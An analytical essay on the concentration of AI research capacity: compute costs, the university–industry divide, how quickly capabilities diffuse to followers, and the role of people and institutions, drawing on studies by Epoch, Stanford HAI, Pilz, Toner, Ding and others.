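Demand for ordinary computing seems to have moved from high elasticity to low. Americans spent almost nothing on computers in 1959 and about 1 per cent of GDP on them by 2000, while the price of computation collapsed. The share declined after the dot-com crash, although prices kept falling. Epoch suggests that the market had become saturated, since a second mobile phone is of little use to someone who already has one. Demand for AI could follow the same pattern if AI stays at the level of chatbots. But if AI can replace workers, companies might spend on it what they now spend on wages. Wages come to about 60 per cent of American GDP, compared with 0.6 per cent for all computing hardware.

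According to Epoch, spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved quickly. This disproves the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase. Investors might have paid for larger models anyway, because larger models kept performing better.

The spread of research also depends on what the extra money buys. If cheaper AI attracts more customers, companies need more chips to serve them. A newcomer can train a good model without matching those chips, but it does have to match larger training runs. Epoch draws a related distinction between techniques. Distillation mostly helps developers reach a level that others have already reached, so its main effect is to widen access. DeepSeek's changes to the design of V3 should also improve much larger models, which gives the richest developers a reason to spend more.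 An efficient method can therefore both widen access and raise the cost of reaching the frontier, provided it keeps working at the largest scale.

### Warnings of a divided field

The worry goes back to *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI study of how much computing the most influential models had needed. Until 2012 the amount doubled about every two years, in line with improvements in individual chips. From 2012 to 2018 it doubled every 3.4 months, which multiplied it by about 11.5 each year. No university's budget grows nearly that fast. In 2019 Steve Lohr warned in the New York Times that pioneering AI research would become "a field of haves and have-nots", in which the haves would be mainly a few big technology companies.

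Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, tested whether this was happening. They collected 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 57 leading computer science conferences. Ten of the conferences were about AI, and the other 47 covered subjects such as mobile computing and algorithms. They used the 2012 ImageNet contest as the dividing line, because a neural network trained on GPUs won that image-recognition competition by a margin that surprised the field. For each AI conference, they statistically combined the non-AI conferences into an artificial one that closely matched it up to 2012, then measured how far the two diverged afterwards.

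The table gives the estimated change in papers per AI conference per year. The first column of numbers counts a paper for every group with at least one author on it, and the second divides credit for each paper among its authors.

| Group | Any author counts | Credit divided |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
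| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

For scale, the average conference had 23 papers a year from large technology firms and 22 from universities ranked 301 to 500. When Ahmed and Wahed repeated the analysis for software engineering conferences, or assumed a false break in 2009, they found no effect on the technology firms' papers. The losses are measured against the artificial comparison, and AI conferences grew quickly in these years, so a university could publish more papers than before and still be counted as having a loss.

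The top universities gained largely by working with companies. Papers written jointly by firms and universities rose by about 41 per conference each year, while papers by firms alone rose by 8. About 26 of the joint papers involved a top-50 university, and only 4 involved a university ranked 301 to 500. Academics could thus get access to computing power through a company, but companies mostly chose universities that were already strong.

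The study is good evidence that deep learning divided the field, but weaker evidence that computing was the reason. Ahmed and Wahed compared the wording of papers and found that large firms did more deep learning than universities. Access to computing could explain this, but so could access to large private datasets and experienced researchers, which deep learning also made more valuable and which the big firms had more of.

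Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined about 650 notable models and singled out those in the top quarter for training compute among models of their time. University laboratories built about 65 per cent of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of industry researchers built 81 per cent of them in 2022. Companies alone made 16 of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, and universities alone made one.

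A list of notable models could exaggerate the role of companies, because a model may qualify by being in a popular product. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore dropped models that qualified only through wide use or deployment. They also compared the hardware reported in 2021 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Teams with industry members used hardware about five times as powerful as that of academic teams, and about 30 per cent of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. They attribute these differences only partly to money. Large clusters also require specialised engineers, whom universities seldom employ, and many academics study questions that don't need such clusters.

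The latest figures are even more lopsided. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's count, companies made 87, companies and universities together made five, universities alone made one, and other organisations made two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42, or 44 per cent. This count covers all notable models and not only the largest, so it is not directly comparable with the series from Besiroglu and colleagues, but including smaller models should have raised the universities' share.

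### What it costs to be at the frontier

Training costs rose steeply over the same period. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $40 million, including electricity and the value the hardware lost during use. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. A newcomer can rent instead, but the computing for a run costs about twice as much on average at public cloud prices as it does for an owner, and someone must have a large enough cluster available.

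Cottier and colleagues extended their growth rate of 2.4 times a year and expected the largest run to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Poleg's more recent estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars a run suggests that costs are rising a little more slowly.

Company spending has risen much faster than the cost of a training run. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent more than forty times as much on compute and infrastructure as in all of 2023. Much of this pays for serving customers, which a research group does not have to do. But because experiments take far more computing than final training runs, a group that could raise enough money for one frontier run would still be far short of what frontier research costs.

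### The forecast that growth would soon stop

If compute had stopped growing, the rest of the field could have caught up. In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that shares its title with OpenAI's study, Lohn and Musser (2022) predicted that compute could not keep growing at the rate of the 2010s for much longer. They measured training in petaFLOPS-days, the work that a computer doing a thousand trillion operations a second completes in a day, and priced one at about $450 on Google's chips. Under OpenAI's trend, a model at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million to train.

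They then extended the trend. The largest model would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, an American laser-fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), by October 2022, and as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023. In June 2026 it would cost more than the GDP of the United States. The 54 months to that date contain about 16 doublings, which multiply the cost by some 60,000. Even if the computation a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027, only 11 months later.

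Money was one of three limits Lohn and Musser identified. They estimated that if training compute kept growing on trend, a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years by December 2025. Coordinating so many processors was also getting harder, because the chips have to keep exchanging results, which slows the work. They therefore expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it had not done so already. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, compared with the 20,000 expected from the trend.

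The prediction that this trend could not continue was correct. June 2026 has passed, and the most expensive training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, not the roughly $25 trillion the trend implied. The supply of chips alone would have prevented such growth. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, so the computing used to train a single model could not keep growing 11.5 times a year.

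Lohn and Musser's forecast of what would follow has held up less well. They thought progress would come to rely far more on efficient algorithms and specialised applications than on massive increases in compute, and they advised governments to invest in talent instead of trying to outspend rivals. Algorithms did improve, but the leading developers continued to outspend everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that the compute for frontier language models grows fivefold each year, or 1,400-fold in four and a half years, where the old trend would have given 60,000-fold. Even the slower growth was far more than universities could match. Lohn and Musser had warned that research would get harder for most of the field if only the richest organisations held the largest models, and that warning did not depend on their forecast.

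### What an academic can train

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academic researchers, mostly doctoral students, at 35 institutions about the computing available to them. A typical respondent could use between one and eight GPUs for a few days at a time, and the better-equipped could use them for weeks. About 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing, and 41 per cent said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines. Only 17 per cent trained language or vision models from scratch, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters. The sample was small and recruited through social media and word of mouth, so these percentages are rough.

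Khandelwal and colleagues then tested how quickly such equipment could train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters that its developers had trained on 64 GPUs in three days. With default settings, four of Nvidia's A100 chips would need 41 days to repeat the training. After trying many combinations of techniques for saving memory and increasing speed, they reduced this to 18 days without changing the training recipe. They timed a few steps for each model and extrapolated to the full run, so an actual run might take somewhat longer. The table shows their estimates, in days, for models of different sizes, with the approximate price of each machine.

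| Model | Four A100s ($85,000) | Eight A100s ($160,000) | Eight H100s ($250,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 | 32 |

This is more than many academics assume they can do, and a well-run laboratory could train models with a few billion parameters. But each entry in the table is for a single run, so comparing five training methods on the billion-parameter model would take four A100s three months.

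The gap to the frontier is also large. Four A100s running for 18 days at their full listed speed perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations, while training GPT-4 took on the order of 10²⁵, thousands of times as many. The gap has probably grown since the survey. At Epoch AI's estimated rates, two and a half years of better chips let the same budget buy about 2.7 times as much computation, while the computation used in frontier training runs grew about 56-fold. A laboratory with a flat budget would have fallen behind by a further factor of about 20.

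### Research that needs little computing

The usual reply is that much good research does not need a large computer. Lohn and Musser give the example of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it took a few weeks on 16 of Google's AI chips and probably cost tens of thousands of dollars, which a university could have afforded, whereas GPT-3 cost millions. However, AlphaFold came from DeepMind, which belongs to Google, and the price of the final training run leaves out the researchers' salaries and all the earlier experiments.

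A more recent case is OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Stanford HAI reports that it matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and credits the careful selection and cleaning of its training data. So ideas can make up for a great deal of computing, at least on some tests. But the model is small only compared with frontier models. Judging by Pythia's training times, training it on the same amount of text as Pythia would take eight A100s about a year, and developers now train models of this size on far more text.

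Plenty of research also involves no large training run. The number of AI publications worldwide rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, so the field has not shrunk to a few firms. Controlled experiments on small models can correct mistakes that the leaders have made. Khandelwal and colleagues recall that OpenAI's image model CLIP impressed the field in 2021, and that researchers credited its success mainly to one feature of its training. It took two years for more careful experiments to show that they had given that feature too much credit. If more groups with modest equipment had been doing such experiments, the field might have found this out sooner. Concentration is therefore strongest in building large models, and it affects other research only to the extent that the research depends on those models.

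### Working on models that companies release

Universities can also study and adapt models that others have trained. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, researchers produced a literature on how it works, which they called BERTology. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3 per cent of the conference's papers. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 57 per cent of academics used their GPUs to analyse models, and between 70 and 80 per cent used them for tasks such as adapting models, running them and training small ones.

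Releasing a model's parameters closes much of the gap between large firms and other groups in research on finished models. A group that could never have trained BERT could still examine every parameter in it. Releasing parameters helps much less with research on how to train models. According to Stanford HAI, developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and they released it as open source for only four. An academic who has only the parameters can study what training produced but usually can't repeat the training with one thing changed.

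Academics who work this way also depend on what companies choose to release. In 2025, the most common form of release was access through an interface on the developer's servers, which accounted for 45 of the 95 models. Open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones. Besiroglu and colleagues add that a popular open model can become a standard and discourage people from developing alternatives. In that case, the company that released it influences the direction of academic research even though it gave the model away.

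### Public computers for researchers

Governments can provide computing power directly. The United States has set up the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and Britain its AI Research Resource, both partly to help academics who lack computing. Earlier, in 2022, the international collaboration BigScience trained the language model BLOOM with support from France's public supercomputing agency, GENCI. BLOOM has about as many parameters as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

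Public supercomputers have not usually brought universities to the frontier. When Besiroglu and colleagues did their survey, the largest model of its kind from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. Its developers trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, but still used less than 1 per cent of the compute used for the largest industry model. The gap between universities and industry may be narrower in China, where government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have given researchers unusually large amounts of money and computing.

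Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed that Swiss universities would soon share a public cluster of 10,000 H100 chips. If a single project had the whole cluster and ran it at 40 per cent of its listed speed, it could perform about as many operations in a month or so as GPT-4's training took. But the universities have to share the cluster, and it amounts to only about 0.06 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, which Stanford HAI puts at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s.

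How a programme supplies computing affects how much researchers get. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving the same hardware from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The purchase price excludes electricity and staff, but a government that hands out cloud credits at list prices probably still pays much more per hour of research than one that buys machines. A lack of skilled staff is also a limit, because few academics have experience running large clusters. Lohn and Musser therefore advised NAIRR to pay for training as well as chips. They thought the programme was unlikely to match the computing that major research centres already used, but expected moderately sized models to yield useful results.

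## The view that capabilities spread after a delay while the leaders stay ahead

A university that cannot afford to train today's best model may be able to train an equally capable one in a few years, once chips are cheaper and methods more efficient. By then, the leading companies will probably have trained something better. On this view, research capacity spreads as more and more developers reach each level of capability after a delay, and forecasters mainly need to estimate how long that delay will be.

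### One fall in cost, two effects

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the process with a simple two-step model. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, where *f*ₕ depends on hardware price-performance. Training then turns those operations into performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ depends on algorithmic efficiency. The paper calls the performance that a given investment buys, *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), compute efficiency. Better chips and better algorithms both raise it, so the whole curve of performance against investment moves up over time.

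Because the curve slopes upwards, moving it up also moves it to the left. The leftward shift is the access effect, and the upward shift is the performance effect. The main example is an image classifier whose training cost fell about two hundredfold between 2017 and 2021. By 2021 a student could afford training that had once needed a small grant, while anyone who still had the original budget could use about 200 times as much effective compute, meaning computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Training costs for language models also fell. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match the model for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

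Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance from capability. Performance is a direct measurement, such as a language model's error in predicting text, and it improves smoothly. A capability is something a model can do, such as solving programming problems, and it may appear suddenly when performance passes a threshold. They imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first and has a monopoly on it for a while. The company reaches it next, and eventually the individual does too, but by then the large investor has gained new capabilities that nobody else has.

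### How long a follower waits

The model contains no dates, but they are easy to add. Suppose a follower's budget stays at a hundredth of the leader's present budget, and the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor *c* each year. The follower can afford today's frontier model after *t* years, when *c*ᵗ = 100, so *t* = ln 100 ÷ ln *c*. If the cost falls fourfold a year, the wait is about 3.3 years.

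Suppose also that the leader's budget grows 2.5 times a year, close to the 2.4 that Cottier and colleagues estimated for frontier training runs. After 3.3 years it has grown 21-fold, and the leader's budget is about 2,100 times the follower's, up from 100 times. The follower now has a model as good as the best one from 3.3 years earlier, but the leader's newest model uses about 2,100 times as much effective compute as the follower's. The next table varies only the rate at which costs fall.

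| Annual fall in the cost of a fixed capability | Years until the follower matches today's frontier | Budget gap by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 44,000 to 1 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 4,700 to 1 |
| 4-fold | 3.3 | 2,100 to 1 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 625 to 1 |

The follower's wait depends much more on how fast the cost falls than on the size of its budget. If the cost falls fourfold each year, doubling the budget shortens the wait by only six months. If the cost falls twofold each year instead, the wait grows by more than three years.

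The 3.3-year lag applies only to today's frontier. Because the leader's budget keeps growing, the follower will match the leader's model from a year from now about four years after it is built, and the lag grows by about eight months each year after that. A follower whose budget also grew 2.5-fold a year would stay exactly two years behind, because both developers' effective compute would grow tenfold a year and the leader's would remain a hundred times as large. So a government that funds a single national training run should expect to fall further behind, even if its first model is respectable.

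Pilz and colleagues begin by assuming that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that developers have only the models they train themselves. If followers benefit less than leaders, they take longer to match the leaders' capabilities. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023, so many advances now reach other developers only through leaks, independent rediscovery or employees who change jobs. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips and probably get them for less than their customers pay. A follower who misses some of these gains might see costs fall threefold a year instead of fourfold, which adds almost a year to the wait.

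Open releases and thefts shorten the delay before a capability spreads. They can eliminate the delay for groups that want to use or adapt the capability, but not for groups that want to develop the next one.

A leader can also run out of useful improvements. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer laboratory gains little from greater accuracy. Once the leader reaches such a ceiling, the performance effect no longer helps it, but the access effect still helps everyone else. Pilz and colleagues treat these ceilings as specific to certain applications, and note that even a tiny advantage can remain valuable in direct competition, such as financial trading or a lawsuit.

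### The prediction that followers will converge on the leaders

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models in general face something like a ceiling. They expect diminishing returns to become so strong that even a company whose budget grows exponentially will eventually have little advantage over developers with small, constant budgets, whose products they call meek models. The argument starts from a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a model's loss to the compute *C* used to train it:

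L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text, so lower is better. Training cannot bring it below 1.7, because human writing is not fully predictable. The loss above 1.7 is called reducible loss, and each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of what remains. A tenfold increase therefore lowers the loss by about 0.26 when the reducible loss is 0.85, but by only 0.03 when it is 0.10.

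They compare two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, and both developers benefit fully. Together these rates multiply to 3.9, almost the same as the fourfold annual fall in the earlier example. The follower spends $1,000 every year, while the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 annually. If α is the exponent 0.155 and A is the coefficient 1070, the difference in their losses after *t* years is

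ΔL = A × (3.9ᵗ × 10²⁰)^(−α) − A × (14ᵗ × 10²⁰)^(−α)

where 14 is 3.9 multiplied by the growth in the leader's budget. The table applies the formula to several dates.

| Year | Leader's budget | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

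The difference in loss peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, although the budgets keep diverging. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson date year 0 to 2017, when $1,000 could still pay for a leading model. Year 10 is then 2027, and $340 million is in line with current estimates of what a frontier run costs. The spending in the last row is impossible, since it would take about a year of world economic output. However, they find that the difference in loss hardly changes if the leader's spending stalls after five years. The exponent matters more, since an older scaling law with an exponent of 0.057 delays the peak to about ten years.

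In this analysis, people who only want to run models catch up sooner. The price of running a model of a given quality has fallen at least ninefold a year, and a model with ten times as many parameters corresponds to about a hundred times as much training compute. The gap disappears once users can afford to run the best model available, assuming its developer lets them.

On these assumptions, the follower still falls further behind in time. Its loss in year 10 equals the leader's loss in about year 5, and its loss in year 20 equals the leader's in about year 10. The convergence argument is compatible with this growing delay, but adds the claim that being five or ten years behind will eventually make little difference.

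### Whether a small difference in loss is a small difference in ability

Loss doesn't directly measure a model's usefulness, so the prediction depends on how loss relates to useful work. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The gap between leader and follower on the test therefore starts small, becomes large and then shrinks as both approach the maximum score. When they required several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasted longer.

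They also calculated how much human text an ideal judge would need to tell, with 95 per cent confidence, which of two models predicts it better. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. Using the figures in the table, that is about 13 tokens when the difference is widest, 30 in year 10 and 220 in year 20. The models become harder to tell apart, but 220 tokens is only a long paragraph, and a model working on a research project writes far more than that.

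The researchers have two doubts about their prediction. Few tokens in a large collection of text involve elementary arithmetic, so a model may learn this important skill while barely reducing its average loss. The scaling law also describes how well models imitate a fixed body of human writing, but developers now also train models by reinforcement learning and on artificial data, and the researchers are unsure whether the prediction holds there.

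*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, greatly narrows the claim. It proves that leader and follower converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score, provided that more compute never makes the score worse and both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially. On a measure that has no upper limit and grows somewhat regularly, they converge only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*. The function log log *C* grows extremely slowly, rising as much between 10²⁰ and 10⁴⁰ operations as between 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰.

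The same skill often has measures of both kinds. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps and a model fails at each with probability ε. The longest task it completes with probability *q* then has about −ln *q* ÷ ε steps. A model that fails at 1 per cent of steps can complete a 69-step task half the time, and one that fails at 0.1 per cent can complete a 693-step task half the time. A difference of less than one percentage point on a single step therefore produces a tenfold difference in the length of task the models can finish.

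Fogelson and colleagues argue that error rates fall roughly in proportion to reducible loss. If so, the earlier table implies that the leader can finish tasks about 7 times as long as the follower can in year 10, and about 50 times as long in year 20, even though the difference in loss falls from 0.09 to 0.01.

They illustrate the point with data from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by how long their tasks would take a person. In their example, a follower matches GPT-4 in 2023 and then keeps its budget constant. With the constants they chose, the gap between the leader's and follower's success rates on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls to about 3 by early 2033. By then, however, the leader's model can complete half of the tasks that would take a person seven working years, while the follower's can complete half of those that would take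 just under two weeks. They call the curves stylised estimates, not forecasts. They also assume that task length doubles every seven months, which is slower than METR has measured for recent models.

Whether catching up matters depends on what the follower wants to do. Any cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat people doesn't need a better chess program. Similarly, a group that needs help with hour-long programming tasks may find a cheap model almost as good as the best. But frontier research has no obvious upper limit, and being at the frontier means being ahead of others, so followers could catch up on many useful tasks without catching up in research.

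The leaders' spending also depends on which measures customers care about. If customers only pay for abilities with an upper limit, larger training runs will eventually bring in too little extra revenue to justify their cost, and the budget gap may shrink. Fogelson and colleagues expect some fields to be concentrated and others to be open to many groups.

### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

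The calculations so far assume that a better algorithm multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help at large scale but do little or even do harm at small scale. They measure each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. They class the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, as compute-dependent and estimate its gain at 20 to 50. Rotary embeddings, which give the model each word's position in a sentence, help at any scale, but their gain is only about 1.7.

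The experiment tested several methods on two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two supposedly compute-dependent methods, which simplify how a model relates words to one another, had gains of 0.52 and 0.67 in the smaller model. A gain below 1 means the method did worse than the ordinary one. In the larger model the gains rose to 0.96 and 0.93, which fits the theory, but neither method beat the ordinary one. The compute-independent methods helped less in the larger model, where the gain from a combination of three fell from 3.5 to 1.8. The experiment is suggestive at best, because it covered only two model sizes, both tiny.

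Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give better evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extending their curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives a roughly 350-fold efficiency gain from the transformer and a nearly 4-fold gain from a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data. Those two changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

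The total improvement is about 3,400-fold for large models but less than a hundredfold for small ones. At 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in the period, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give for hardware over ten years. If a follower's algorithms improved 20-fold in a decade and its hardware 1.4-fold a year, it would take about seven years to close a hundredfold gap, instead of 3.3. A real follower with a hundredth of a frontier budget uses far more than 10¹⁶ operations, so it should wait between 3.3 and seven years.

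Scale-dependent innovations also put groups with little compute at a disadvantage in original research. A method that improves only large models may look useless in small ones, so these groups could discover it and then discard it.

It is still uncertain how much past progress depended on scale. The largest transformer that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used to fit their curves had 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 extrapolate a long way. Better settings for the LSTM might also have narrowed the difference. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 2.8-fold annual rate, fits several statistical models to past results and finds that changes in how steeply performance improves with scale contributed little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scales but suggests that developers may have found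 algorithms for large models because those were the models they were building. In that case, researchers who looked for methods that help small models might find more of them.

For measures with an upper limit, scale-dependent progress would delay convergence but not prevent it. Fogelson and colleagues treat such progress as equivalent to faster growth in the leader's budget, which their proof already allows for. Keeping algorithms secret has a similar effect, as long as some progress still reaches everyone.

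### Using the delay to prepare

The delay matters for policy because some capabilities could be dangerous if many people had them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government can track how fast the best systems are advancing by watching the few developers with enormous clusters. But to stop novices from engineering smallpox, it has to control a fixed level of capability that keeps getting cheaper to reach.

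She compares this with an imaginary world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that real nuclear controls required treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that governments could enforce them to some extent only because weapons need enriched uranium.

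Toner therefore proposes to treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, that could mean helping power and water companies improve their security and building defensive tools with the best models. For biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise proposes reducing the harm a capability causes at a given level of spread, because limiting the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows and blocks good uses along with bad ones.

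The length of the buffer depends on which group one is worried about. If a capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and the cost falls fourfold a year, a group with $1 million can train it after 3.3 years and one with $10,000 after 6.6. But if the developer publishes the parameters, or someone steals them, both groups can have it at once. Toner therefore favours keeping the most advanced models private for months or years before comparable open ones appear, even though she rejects indefinite nonproliferation. She also wants better forecasts, since the buffer starts when people clearly see a capability coming. A reliable warning a year before the leaders reach a capability would add a year of preparation without slowing anyone down.

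Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders could use their better models for defence, such as by finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even near a performance ceiling, the leaders could run many more copies of their models than an attacker could. This may not work in biology, where a very capable model might fail to find a cure for a toxin designed by a somewhat weaker one. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson point out that a trusted organisation could lengthen the delay by investing heavily and getting further ahead, but this would also give a small group more power.

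Export controls on chips can also prolong the delay. Fogelson and colleagues expect a restricted country to catch up eventually on capabilities that have an upper limit, if its hardware and algorithms keep improving exponentially, even at a slower rate. Where more capability is always useful, controls could make the gap last. Toner considers controls useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit who can build the clusters that frontier training requires.

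She acknowledges that the buffer may not always be long enough. If AI advances so quickly that several new threats appear within a few years, governments may fail to prepare for all of them. Researchers might also find a technique that makes existing models much better at hacking. Anyone who had already downloaded those models could apply it immediately, leaving almost no buffer.

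## The view that people and institutions matter more than computers

The fourth view holds that a group able to pay for a training run may still be unable to carry one out, although estimates of how long a follower must wait usually assume that it can. A government that can order chips can't order a team that has trained large models before. Cheap computing would therefore increase the number of groups that own suitable machines much faster than the number that can do research with them.

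Meta's copy of GPT-3 gives some idea of what such a team has to know. Meta trained the copy, OPT-175B, on 992 Nvidia A100 chips over about two months from late 2021, and later published the engineers' logbook. The engineers had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines because of hardware failures. When the training became unstable, they went back to an earlier saved version and continued with smaller adjustments to the model's parameters. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 was little help with this because it did not describe the training software.

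Engineers learn to handle such problems mainly by training large models, so they learn at organisations that already have large computers. A newcomer can hire these engineers away, but there are few of them, and it also has to give them colleagues, a steady budget and the authority to stop an expensive run.

### Creating a technology and adopting it

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in the spread of weapons. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applies his adoption capacity theory, which holds that an innovation spreads more slowly the more money and organisational change it demands. The financial demand depends on the cost of each unit of hardware and on whether the technology also has commercial uses. The organisational demand depends on how far a military must change its idea of its main task, and on whether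 the change threatens an influential group, such as an air force's fighter pilots.

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it used carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy this approach and failed, even though everyone could see by then that it worked.

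Horowitz argues that the financial barrier to AI lies in creating it. The more computing an algorithm takes to train, the fewer countries can create it, but a trained algorithm is software and needs far less computing to run. If computing kept getting cheaper, he expected countries with advanced technology companies to benefit sooner than the rest. If computing stayed too expensive for companies in most countries, he expected AI to spread only through trade, agreements between governments, or espionage.

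His claims about money are therefore about research, and they are close to the view that rising costs concentrate research in fewer groups. His claims about organisation are about military use, so applying them to research requires also arguing that a laboratory, like a military, has a settled idea of its task and may overlook a method that doesn't fit.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, separates invention from adoption more sharply. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he calls a country's ability to produce breakthroughs its innovation capacity, and its ability to spread them through the economy its diffusion capacity. A few excellent laboratories may be enough to produce breakthroughs, but spreading them requires many competent engineers in ordinary firms. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues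 that training these engineers has mattered more to the rise of great powers than being first to invent. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) applies the distinction to China and argues that most assessments of its rise put too much weight on novel advances.

This theory is about the use of AI. Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that it was especially relevant to economic competition and less relevant to other ways AI could affect national security. He has made a separate claim about research. Interviewed for EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he called China "very much a fast follower" in AI and rejected the belief that it was about to overtake the United States. China could catch up in research and still adopt AI slowly, while a country with no research capacity could adopt foreign models throughout its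 economy.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation project was an early government attempt to build AI research capacity. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 and set up an institute in Tokyo, ICOT, to run it. The institute's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, staffed it with young researchers on loan from Japan's leading electronics companies, so the project covered people as well as machines.

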